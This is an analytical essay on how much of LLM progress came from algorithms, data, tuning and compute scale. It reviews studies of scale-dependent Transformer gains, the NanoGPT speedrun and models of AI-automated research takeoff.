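They found the same pattern when they started from an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common design for language models before the Transformer. An LSTM reads a text one piece at a time and carries a running summary forward, whereas a Transformer can look back directly at every earlier piece. Multiplying the gains from each part predicted a total gain of 21.7× from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, but the measured gain was 7.9×. A different way of reading the training curves gives 5.9×.

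Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by analogy with a car. A Ford Model T engine may do far worse in a modern car than it did in the original Model T, because it doesn't suit the other parts. Testing it there would therefore exaggerate how much the newer engine improved on the old one. The same may be true of components in a neural network. So multiplying the gains in a list like Amodei's, with many of 1.2× and some of 2×, is a reliable way to get the total only if each gain was measured on top of the others.

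Gundlach and colleagues then included figures from other papers for changes they couldn't test. Mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text, might contribute 2×, better data 3×, and better ways of splitting text into pieces 1.6×. Multiplied by the measured 7.9×, these gains come to about 76×, or about 1/290 of Ho and colleagues' 22,000×.

At this small scale, the experiments count against the many-improvements view. People spent years refining the Transformer's components, yet the four refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved only about a quarter of the compute in total. Someone who expects progress to hit a ceiling quickly would predict roughly that. But if small savings can't explain the 22,000× gain, either that figure is badly wrong or something else produced most of the gain.

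### A gain that grows without new ideas

The missing factor could come from scale-dependent improvements, meaning improvements whose compute-equivalent gain changes as training compute grows. Suppose that a new method has this gain over an old one:

f(C) = (C/10^16)^0.25

If the old method needs C operations to reach some result, the new method needs C/f(C), where f(C) = (C/10^16)^0.25. At C = 10^16, f is 1 and the new method saves nothing. At C = 10^20, f is 10,000^0.25, or 10, so the new method needs 10^19 operations. At C = 10^24, f is 100, so it needs 10^22.

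The gain has risen from 10× to 100× without any new invention. If C grows 4.1 times a year, the trend in training compute that Gundlach and colleagues use, this takes about six and a half years. The gain rises by 42% a year, because 4.1^0.25 is about 1.42. An analyst who compared each year's best model with the old method would record steady algorithmic progress and might well attribute it to many discoveries. A university group limited to 10^16 operations would see no progress. Below that level the new method is worse than the old one, so a researcher with a very small computer would probably reject it.

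The Transformer behaves much like the method in this example. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and measured how quickly the avoidable part of the loss fell as they used more compute. For LSTMs it fell in proportion to C^−0.067, and for the Retro Transformer in proportion to C^−0.089. To find the gain, we set the two losses equal:

a · C^−0.067 = b · (C/f)^−0.089

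Solving this for f shows that f grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.089), or almost exactly C^0.25. Every ten-thousandfold increase in compute therefore makes the Transformer's advantage about ten times larger.

In their experiments, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a fairly high loss, and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower one. Extending the curves to the training compute of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives an advantage of about 77 times. As they grew, the modern and Retro Transformers improved at nearly the same rate, with exponents of 0.093 and 0.089. The choice of rule for adjusting the parameters also made little difference to the exponent. So the savings from switching to the Transformer grew with scale, while those from the refinements since 2017 stayed roughly fixed.

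### Two changes and most of the gain

The other large change was in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. Training compute is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to learn from less text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that put most of any extra compute into larger models. With a hundred times more compute, a developer who followed it would make the model about 29 times larger and use 3.5 times more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, so the same developer should make both about ten times larger. People call this the Chinchilla rule, after a model that Hoffmann's team trained.

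The Chinchilla rule saves more at larger scales, because Kaplan's rule gets further from the best balance as scale increases. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives a saving of just under 2× at 10^21 operations and 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22, the level they use for 2023.

They multiplied everything together at that level:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
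| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| All the other improvements they included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

Most of the 2.6× is the factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts, which comes from other papers. The total works out to about 2.1× a year. Ho and colleagues' 22,000× is still 6.5 times larger, and better data or improvements that nobody tested may account for the remaining gap. But the gap had been 290×, so growing gains could explain most of the original gap.

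If this reconstruction is right, two changes account for 88% of the progress, and much of what looked like a long series of inventions was those two changes producing larger gains as companies bought more chips. That removes much of the evidence from language models for the many-improvements view, at least for pretraining.

The result gives little support to the simple-core view, though. A single design change produced a gain of hundreds of times, which fits the belief in large, simple insights. But the gain took six years and an enormous increase in computing power to appear. Byrnes expects a new method to become powerful on a few chips, and the Transformer's advantage at that scale is modest.

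The quick-ceiling view fits best. Once people had the Transformer, they found only small savings at a fixed scale, and most later gains came with more computing power. The Chinchilla rule fits this view less well. Anyone with a large budget could have balanced parameters and text better in 2020, with no new hardware and hardly any new code, yet developers who followed Kaplan's rule missed the saving for two years. Later studies traced the mistake partly to the small models in Kaplan's experiments. So part of the progress in the table came from correcting an error, and the field was further from its ceiling than people believed.

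Whether the Transformer counts as one change is also debatable. The Retro Transformer differs from an LSTM in many ways, and Gundlach and colleagues didn't break that step down into parts as they did the later ones. Someone who does could count several ideas behind the 352×, some older than the 2017 paper.

Gains that grow with compute also make "the rate of algorithmic progress" ambiguous. Suppose a company trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, each time with more compute. Compared with an LSTM, its methods seem to improve by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as the scale grows. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, its advantage stays at 2×, so the rate of improvement is zero. Both calculations are correct, but the 63% depends on compute growing each year. A forecaster who assumes it will continue on a fixed number of chips is therefore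 mistaken, which matters for predictions about AI that does its own research.

Better methods have helped small developers much less than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 operations, progress over the whole period may have amounted to only about 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give over ten years.

### How far to trust the reconstruction

The largest weakness is how far the conclusion extrapolates from the experiments. The biggest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and the biggest LSTM about 20 million. All the final runs took three days on eight chips. Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves by about five orders of magnitude, to the scale of 2023, but curves that are straight over the range of the experiments may bend beyond it.

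A small error in the exponents therefore has a large effect. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the Transformer's by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Their earlier abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, put the total at 6,930×, about twice the current figure. The total is very uncertain. The share that comes from the two large changes is less uncertain, since they made up most of the progress in every case the team tried.

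The comparison may have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to train Transformers of every size but have published very little on how to do the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each design, used the number of layers that worked best, and removed dropout, a standard technique, when it hurt performance. But they acknowledge that better settings could exist, and if those settings made LSTMs scale better, the 352× figure would shrink.

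Without the Transformer, researchers would have kept improving LSTMs, so it is unlikely that anyone would have trained a 2017-style LSTM with 10^22 operations. A later version, xLSTM, reportedly works about as well as a Transformer. The 352× figure compares the Transformer with the older LSTM design, so it probably overstates how much AI depended on the Transformer.

Another problem is that improvements can do more than save compute. Large training runs can fail in ways that small ones don't. The numbers inside the network may grow out of control, or the chips may run out of memory. Many of the changes since 2017 prevent such failures. They seem to add almost nothing to a model with a few million parameters, but the Retro Transformer might not train properly at 2023 scale without them. If so, the Transformer's growing advantage depended on many small fixes whose contribution barely shows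 in the table. This is the best remaining argument for the many-improvements view in pretraining.

Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test data or post-training, and they covered methods only up to 2023. Anson Ho points out that models kept improving during 2025 although training compute hardly grew, which gains that grow with compute can't explain. He suspects better data is the reason. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, a change in post-training, as an improvement as big as the Transformer, at least on some tests. That would make it another single change worth about 10×.

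### Other experiments

Epoch AI has published experiments in which a University of Chicago team tested individual improvements on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Josephson (2025) summarises them in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* is about the same work. Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way of doing the Transformer's main calculation, together gave a gain of about 3.5×. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, gave no gain in training at that size.

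The team estimated the gain from the Transformer at 10× to 50× at large scale and concluded that improvements of this kind account for perhaps 99% of past gains. This matches Gundlach and colleagues' pattern, but it is weaker evidence, because the team tested only one size of model and relied on other papers to judge what happens at larger sizes. The 3.5× isn't directly comparable with the 1.33× for the Retro Transformer, because the two teams tested different components and FlashAttention saves time without reducing the number of operations.

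Josephson argues that discovering the most important improvements requires large computers. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* replied that researchers found the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention in experiments of about 10^19 operations, roughly a ten-millionth of the compute in the largest training runs, so an improvement that helps most at a huge scale can still be visible at a small one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that such ideas get easier to notice as computers grow. If nobody had invented the Transformer before 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by 100×, compared with 1,000× for a good one, and the gain would still be impossible to miss. On this argument, better hardware reduces the skill and labour that a discovery takes, which fits the quick-ceiling view.

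Forethought also thinks Gundlach and colleagues understate the effect of scale. They treat mixture-of-experts as a fixed gain of 2×, but two other papers found that the gain grows with scale. One estimated 7× at 10^22 operations, and the other 20× at 10^20. Using 7× in the table would raise the total to about 12,000× and reduce the small improvements' share to 3% on a logarithmic scale. Three large changes, instead of two, would then account for nearly all of the total.

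Patel and Han (2026) came closest to a replication in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models using one published language model recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025, starting with GPT-2. At 10^19 operations, six years of better recipes raised compute efficiency 3.7×, or about 24% a year. All the recipes are Transformers, so this supports the finding that refinements since 2017 have helped little at a small scale. Better data helped more, raising efficiency about 12×. The newest recipe and the newest data together raised it only about 15×, rather than the 44× predicted by multiplying the two gains, so these gains seem to overlap as well.

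*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, and attributes the fall to better algorithms. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence above. The fall is about 2.5× a year, close to Ho and colleagues' original rate. GPT-2 was already a Transformer and the target stayed the same, so a gain that grows with scale can't explain it. Training time also falls when engineers use their chips better, so the figure doesn't measure only savings in operations. But 700× is nearly 200 times the gain Patel and Han found for model recipes. Unless data and chip tuning explain almost all of that difference, people have found many savings at a fixed scale that the other experiments didn't include.

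## Data, tuning and staff: the work behind the gains

Much of the 700-fold fall in GPT-2's training time seems to come from using chips more efficiently, which experiments that count operations don't measure. METR (2026) compares two estimates for the years since 2019. Whitfill's figure of 707× covers all the time saved on the same hardware, including savings from FlashAttention and less precise arithmetic. But Whitfill and Gundlach both find that the number of operations needed fell by only 1.6–1.7× a year, or 27–41× over seven years. More efficient use of the chips would account for the remaining factor of 17–26. A list of algorithmic ideas gives little sense of how much engineering work that took.

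### Byrnes's five kinds of progress

Byrnes tries to cover the whole field in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He wrote it quickly and has never trained a language model. He revised it heavily in February 2026 after commenters corrected him.

| Kind of change | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Transformer, mixture-of-experts | The Transformer itself, then perhaps 10× since 2018 |
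| Handling long inputs | Storing less information about each piece of text | Probably very important, but he has no figure |
| Tuning for particular hardware | FlashAttention, less precise arithmetic | Perhaps 20× over a careless first version, with a ceiling |
| Data | Filtering, examples written by experts, distillation | Large, but he has no general figure |
| Changes that efficiency doesn't capture | Training on people's ratings, training to reason, images | None |

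Byrnes's 10× for the core algorithm is a loose guess. It combines about 3× for mixture-of-experts, up to 1.5× for refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2× for methods they didn't. In his first version, he estimated 3–5×, but he raised it after a commenter listed more than a dozen methods from recent Chinese models that the experiments had left out. One was Muon, a newer rule for adjusting the parameters, which the commenter thought was worth about 2× by itself.

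A Transformer uses stored information about every earlier piece of text, so long inputs take a lot of memory. With the original design, memory ran short beyond a fairly low length and the chips sat almost idle. Multi-query attention made longer inputs practical in 2019, with some loss of quality, and later designs recovered most of that loss. In the University of Chicago team's experiments, multi-query attention gave no gain in training, so a measure of training compute can miss a change that users would notice immediately.

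Engineers have to start tuning again whenever the hardware changes, so years of difficult work can leave the measured rate of progress near zero. Large training runs have used between 30% and 55% of their chips' theoretical speed since 2019, because engineers kept up as the job got harder. A 2019 program reached 30% on a single chip, and Meta reached 39% on 32,000 chips in 2025. The same commenter cited the steady percentages as an objection to Byrnes's figure of 20×, but that figure compares a careless program with a well-tuned one on the same machine.

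### GPT-2 for $73

Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains a language model from scratch. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy calculates that OpenAI's original GPT-2 run used 32 of Google's chips for seven days at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. Nanochat now scores slightly higher than GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests after three hours of training on eight H100 chips, which costs about $73. The cost has fallen by a factor of nearly 600 in seven years, or about 2.5× a year.

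Byrnes splits the fall like this:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (core algorithm) × 2.5 (tuning) × 8 (data) = 600

Only the 6 comes from a measurement. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, which compounds to about 6.3 times as much over seven years. Byrnes guessed the other three factors, choosing them to give the right total. Any three numbers that multiply to 100, such as 10, 5 and 2, would fit equally well, so the exercise shows only that his account is possible.

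Patel and Han's experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* is a rough check on Byrnes's figures, since it also compares 2019 methods with recent ones on fairly easy tests. It found separate gains of 3.7× from model recipes and 12× from data, close to Byrnes's 5× and 8×. But the newest recipe and data together gave only about 15×, while Byrnes's figures multiply to 40×. If 15× is also right for nanochat, tuning must account for nearly 7× instead of 2.5×. One commenter doubted that tuning could have done so much, because GPT-2 ran on Google's chips, which are unusually easy to keep in full use. Nobody has settled this, though anyone could, since nanochat is free to download and costs little to run.

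### The dispute over 4× a year

Byrnes finds Amodei's guess of 4× a year very hard to believe. Over seven years, that rate would compound to about 16,000×. Allowing for some vagueness, Byrnes takes Amodei to mean at least 3,000×, still far more than Byrnes can find in the core algorithm. He suspects Amodei counts some gains twice.

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and uses 60% of their theoretical speed, which is equivalent to 6,000 perfectly used chips. It buys another 10,000, but the larger cluster is harder to coordinate and runs at only 40%, equivalent to 8,000. Engineers then find ways to get back to 60%, or 12,000. The company might record this as a 1.5× improvement in its methods. But its useful computation has only doubled, in line with its number of chips, so anyone who multiplies the 1.5× by the doubling in chips gets 3× and overstates the gain by half. The same double counting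 can happen when a new chip supports less precise arithmetic and engineers work out how to use it, because the chip's specifications already include the saving.

Several commenters replied that Amodei was describing the rate in 2025, not the average since 2018. Byrnes thought this reading was too generous, because the easy gains should have come earlier. One commenter answered that many more researchers now work on the problem.

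Amodei's own words support the commenters, because he said that progress had probably sped up a lot since his team's 2020 estimate of 1.68× a year. If the yearly rate rose from there by a steady percentage to 4× in 2025, the total for those five years would be about 117×, whereas a constant 4× would give 1,024×. Byrnes's figure of 3,000× is therefore not a fair summary of what Amodei wrote. The charge of double-counting has better support, because Amodei remarked just before giving his own number that the older one left out efficiency and hardware. This suggests that his 4× includes some of the benefit of better chips.

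Another commenter assumed that Amodei's gains included better data, since people use algorithms to filter text. Byrnes doesn't think the wording supports that. But if Amodei did mean to include data, he and Byrnes may disagree about much less than Byrnes thinks.

### How much of the progress is data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data accounts for a large part of what people call algorithmic progress. His best example is the Qwen3 family of models, from 2025, which performs vastly better than the much older Llama 2 family despite having almost the same design and training setup. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3's developers added huge amounts of artificial maths, code and multiple-choice questions, chosen to resemble the tasks people use to test models.

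Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have prepared it from birth for one exam. Llama 2 probably still retains more information from obscure forum posts from 2008, which the tests don't cover. Some of the apparent progress is therefore a better match between the training text and the tests. That progress still has value, because the tests include programming and mathematics, which people want models to be good at.

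Millidge relied on his experience in the field and said he had no very detailed evidence. He proposed training old and new designs on old and new data to see where the gains came from. Patel and Han ran nearly the same experiment a year later and found that the new data contributed about three times as much as the new designs.

They doubt that the result holds for the largest models. A small model can't store much, so the choice of training text matters a great deal. A large one can learn from almost everything, and strict filtering would leave so little text that it would have to train on the same pages dozens of times. Most of the newer collections they tested were also selected from the same web crawl, and selection can improve a fixed stock of text only so much.

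Newer data wasn't always better, either. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, patents and legal opinions, did much worse on Patel and Han's tests than the older set of pages linked from Reddit. This result supports Byrnes's reply to another objection. A commenter had pointed out that Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, matched two families of models from 2023 on a common test with about a tenth of the training compute, and took this as a sign of a large hidden improvement in methods. Byrnes replied that Gopher had been trained on about 20 times as much text from books. His explanation looks fairly good, because both of the 2023 families were trained on the Pile.

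Distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers, can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of a larger model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT.

Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason that running a model of a given quality takes about a third as much computation each year as the year before. A commenter objected that distillation should help only once, when people first adopt it. Byrnes answered with an example in which Alice distils Claude Opus 3.5 into a model with 100 billion parameters, and Bob distils the better Claude Opus 4.5 into one with 40 billion. Bob's smaller model might score as well as Alice's because it was distilled from a better one. Small models can therefore keep improving for as long as large ones do. Distillation explains much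 less about how the largest models improve, since there is no larger model to distil them from.

Data can't always be separated from algorithms. AlphaGo Zero produced all its own training games, so its data was a product of its algorithm. Problems with checkable answers help train a model to reason, but they would have been of little use before anyone had a method for learning from them. The commenter who raised these cases also thought Byrnes was wrong to treat reasoning as separate from efficiency, because a small model that can reason does as well on many tests as a much larger one that can't. That seems right for those tests. Byrnes keeps reasoning separate because the estimates he was disputing don't measure it, and Amodei also discusses it separately from his 4× figure.

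### Sixteen hours for one per cent

The best measurement of labour comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Each record builds on the one before. According to METR, 36 people set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Most of the speed-up came from fairly obvious changes. Shallow and moderate ideas gave about 21×, and one contributor achieved a 30% improvement mainly by switching to a newly released software library.

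In a second study, METR (2026) estimated how long all this took. The researchers interviewed two of the most active contributors and had a language model estimate the hours behind every record. They then raised the model's estimates by 58%, because the contributors remembered spending more time than it had estimated. The total was about 1,650 hours, less than one person-year.

Contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One record came from a small code change. The language model's estimate for it was about 7 hours of work, but the contributor who made it had spent 40 hours reading and experimenting. Another contributor spent about 70 hours on a first record, mostly learning how the program and the contest worked, and 10 minutes on the latest one.

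Since early 2025, each 1% cut in training time has taken about 16 hours of work. That figure held roughly steady while the training time halved, and no single record contributed more than 8%. This seems to fit the view that progress comes from many small improvements, with no sign of a ceiling. But the improvements take very little work. Halving the time again would take 69 cuts of 1%, or about 1,100 hours at the same rate, though METR doubts that the rate will hold for much longer.

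The count leaves out a lot of work that other people did first. By METR's classification, ideas that contributors copied from elsewhere gave a 6.7× speed-up, ideas they adapted gave 3.0×, and ideas they invented gave only 1.6×. An original idea took about eight times as much effort per 1% of speed-up as a copied one. One contributor also spent some 500 hours over a year thinking and chatting about ideas in general. But most of the recent records were original, so the rate of 16 hours per 1% already reflects the effort of inventing things. At that rate, the whole 31-fold speed-up would have taken about 5,500 hours, or just under three person-years.

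Such low figures are possible because the experiments are cheap. A full run takes less than two minutes, and each of the two contributors spent $3,000–4,000 on computing for all their records. One of them said "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute".

### What the companies spend

AI companies can't test their ideas so cheaply. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of models it released. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, artificial data and models that the companies never released. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the gap is probably smaller when measured in computing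 operations than in money.

Companies run so many experiments partly because the results of small ones can be misleading. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Someone has to find out which ideas fail at large scale before the company commits to a training run it can't afford to repeat.

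Spending has risen quickly since then. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, from Tom's Hardware, estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing for all purposes in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

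These companies spend more on computing than on staff. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D computing and $72 million on staff in the first half of 2025. MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D computing and $48 million on staff over the first three quarters.

Figures for research staff alone are harder to find. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, but that includes everyone from researchers to salespeople. At that size, the company's own staff could do at most about 5,300 person-years of research a year. The headcount also leaves out work done by AI. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code that month, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

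Much of the human labour happens outside the AI companies. Millidge estimated that Scale AI and Surge AI, two firms that supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion in 2025, most of it apparently from large AI labs. The money pays doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and example answers. Data firms and labs also build working copies of websites such as Amazon, where models can practise. If half of $1 billion went to experts at $100 an hour, it would buy 5 million hours, or 2,500 person-years. That share and hourly rate are only illustrative, but labour on this scale could easily exceed the time spent inventing new algorithms, and a count of ideas leaves it out.

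Millidge moved towards expecting AGI later because of this spending. He thinks that if developers have to pay experts to cover one skill after another, their models still lack the core of learning that an AGI must have. Byrnes would agree. But companies could also be buying data because it is a quick way to improve a product, whatever the models lack.

### Why a small change can take a lot of work

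Some of the labour arises because the parts of a system depend on each other, as they did in the Retro Transformer experiments. A researcher who adds a new idea to a finished design may need to change other parts too, and has to know the whole system well enough to tell which ones.

The idea behind Muon was short and public, but a company that wanted to use it at a large scale still had work to do. Muon came out of the speedrun, where it worked in a model that trains in minutes. The developers of Kimi K2, a very large Chinese model, combined it with another technique to keep training stable over 15.5 trillion pieces of text. FlashAttention made some training setups three times faster but sped up others much less, so each team had to find out how much it would gain.

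Problems can be hard to spot even in a small program. In the speedrun, the compiled code ignored one of the settings for months before anyone noticed, although dozens of people were searching the code for possible gains. At a large company, different teams change the data, the network and the chips at the same time, so someone with an idea may know little about the parts it will affect.

This argument supports the view that large, experienced teams have an advantage and that takeoff will be slow, but its strength depends on the size of the system. The contributor who spent 70 hours on a first record learned an entire training program in about two working weeks. One person might likewise understand all of a new kind of AI if it ran on a few chips, as Byrnes expects. Greenblatt expects early versions to need a data centre, in which case their developers would face the same problems as today's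 companies.

### Does this history support a quick ceiling?

Byrnes thinks that it does, on balance, though he doesn't consider the comparison strong evidence either way.

The case is good for tuning. A company that already uses 39% of its chips' theoretical speed can gain at most another factor of 2.6 by tuning. The case is weaker for the core algorithm. Progress there has been slow, at perhaps 10× since 2018, but that could mean either that little is left to find or that the remaining ideas are hard to find. In the speedrun, contributors who had already copied most of the known tricks began inventing their own and cut the training time by more than half, so they weren't near a ceiling at that point.

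Much of the improvement in data came from better ways of choosing pages from a web that everyone could already read, and people were still finding large gains this way six years after GPT-2. This makes data the most awkward part for the quick-ceiling view. Byrnes can treat better data as a separate source of progress, since that view takes the data as given, but a better way of choosing pages is a method.

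The record doesn't show that a simple idea always needs thousands of person-years of further work. The speedrun produced a large gain with very little labour. Companies spend billions on experiments, engineering and data, but mostly because they work at an enormous scale, where tests are expensive and failures even more so. Byrnes's estimate of 0–30 person-years is therefore more plausible if researchers can develop the new method through small, cheap experiments that remain informative as the system grows. He expects that they can, but we can't learn from language models whether he is right.

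## What happens when AI does the research

When people do the research, the number of person-years a project needs is a good guide to how long it will take, because companies can't hire good researchers very quickly. But an AI company can add AI researchers by running more copies of its model, and each gain in efficiency lets it run more copies on the same chips. The total amount of work then matters less than whether the workforce grows faster than the work gets harder.

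In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson expect that a company able to train the first AI that can do all AI research could also run millions of copies of it. If each copy were as productive as one good researcher, ten million copies would do a million person-years of work in about five weeks. But the first such AI might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. If it needed 2,000 seconds, ten million copies would do the work of only 5,000 researchers, and the same million person-years would take 200 years.

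### When progress speeds up and when it fizzles out

Eth and Davidson assume a fixed supply of chips, so AI can improve only through better software. Their simplest example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the third takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up.

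Economists use formulas of this kind for technological progress in general:

growth rate of A = c × A^(−β) × R^λ

Here A is efficiency, measured by how much AI labour a fixed set of chips can supply, and R is research effort. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as methods get better, and λ measures how much extra researchers help. Twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast if λ is 1, but they partly duplicate one another's work if it is lower. The constant c sets the starting pace.

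Once AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, R grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1. When λ is 1, r is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research ever done doubles.

Suppose λ is 1 and r is 1.2, which makes β about 0.83. When efficiency doubles, the workforce doubles too, but the next doubling takes 2^0.83, or 1.78, times as much work as the last, so it takes 1.78/2, or 0.89, times as long. If r is 0.8 instead, β is 1.25, so each doubling takes 2.38 times as much work as the last and 1.19 times as long.

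The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes 30 days.

| r | Length of the first five doublings, in days | Time until efficiency has risen 32× |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30, 36, 42, 50, 60 | 219 days |
| 1.2 | 30, 27, 24, 21, 19 | 121 days |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 | 73 days |

At r = 1.2, doubling times shrink so quickly that efficiency would become infinite after about 275 days. That can't happen, so r must eventually fall. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last, yet efficiency still rises more than a hundredfold in the first year. The starting pace can therefore matter more early on than whether r is above 1. If the first doubling took six months instead of one, a 32-fold gain at r = 1.2 would take two years, much longer than in the top row of the table.

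A very fast takeoff is therefore possible on the many-improvements view. If many improvements remain and each is only a little harder to find than the last, r stays above 1 for a long time and AI finds them faster and faster. On the quick-ceiling view, r soon drops towards zero. Eth and Davidson accept that r will eventually reach zero, but they see no reason why the limit should be just above the first AI that can do all AI research. They expect developers to train that AI with far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that much more efficient methods are possible.

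### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from human research by comparing how fast methods improved with how fast the research effort grew. Eth and Davidson collected these figures, most of which come from Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (planning problems such as staff scheduling) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, amount of practice needed | 1.6 |
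| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure, 4, is their own rough calculation. They divided the typical annual improvement in algorithms for very large problems, 28%, by the annual growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States, around 7%.

They consider image recognition the most relevant field. That estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so even the best figure doesn't settle whether r is above 1. It is also based on a count of researchers, which is a poor measure of effort if their average ability changed as the field grew.

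Eth and Davidson then adjust for gains missing from the figures. Counting better ways of using a finished model, as well as better training methods, might double r. Counting new abilities that don't appear as efficiency gains might double it again. They settle on a range of about 1 to 4, then cut it to about 0.5 to 2 because the historical gains came while researchers were getting more and more computing power. These adjustments are guesses, and the final range includes both progress that soon slows and progress that rapidly speeds up. At r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and at r = 2 it takes 0.71 times as long.

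The NanoGPT speedrun, which keeps hardware fixed, is a small piece of evidence. As contributors halved the training time, each 1% cut took about as much work as the one before, so r was far above 1 over that stretch. But the speedrun's experiments are much cheaper than those AI companies run.

### Can labour replace experiments?

A company that runs a thousand times more AI researchers doesn't get a thousand times more chips for their experiments. A simple way to include this is to split research effort into labour L and experiments K:

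R = L^α × K^(1−α)

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means labour can replace experiments more easily. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that researchers working 30 times faster on the same chips would make progress about 7 times faster, which corresponds to an α of roughly 0.55. With that value, a thousand times more labour and no extra experiments would raise research effort about 45-fold.

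The shortage also affects whether progress accelerates. If the number of useful experiments stays fixed while the AI workforce grows with efficiency, progress accelerates only when α × r is greater than 1. If α is 0.55 and r is 1.4, the product is 0.77, so progress would slow down.

But better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, as Eth and Davidson suggest, anyone with a laptop could run experiments that once took a data centre. If the compute needed for an experiment falls as fast as the compute needed for AI labour, K grows in step with A as well, and the condition is again that r is greater than 1. So a lot depends on whether useful experiments have to get bigger as models get better.

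OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from experiments with less than a thousandth of its training compute. But Paino warned that many ideas look good only at a small scale. Researchers can probably predict how well a familiar design will do at a larger scale, but they have more trouble with a new one.

AI researchers could also get more out of each experiment. They could check for mistakes before a run, watch it constantly and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. They might concentrate on prompts, or on the software that lets a model use tools, since testing these takes little computing power. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI researchers short of chips might abandon today's methods for a new paradigm that needs fewer experiments. That would give them a reason to look for the kind of algorithm Byrnes has in mind.

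Training time is a separate problem, because the leading models take months to train. If a run takes two months and researchers then find a 30-fold gain in efficiency, they can make the next run three times shorter and the model ten times larger. If they repeat this after every run, the runs take 60 days, then 20, then about 7, and all the runs after the first take only 30 days in total. But each step requires another 30-fold gain, and researchers have less time to find each one. Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an acceleration rather than prevent it.

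### What gains that grow with scale imply

Most of the measured progress in pretraining seems to have come from a few methods whose advantage grew as developers used more compute. In its notes on these methods, Forethought uses Gundlach and colleagues' results to compare efficiency gains from 2017 to 2025 with and without growth in compute. With compute growing as it did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. If compute had stayed fixed at 10^18 operations, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

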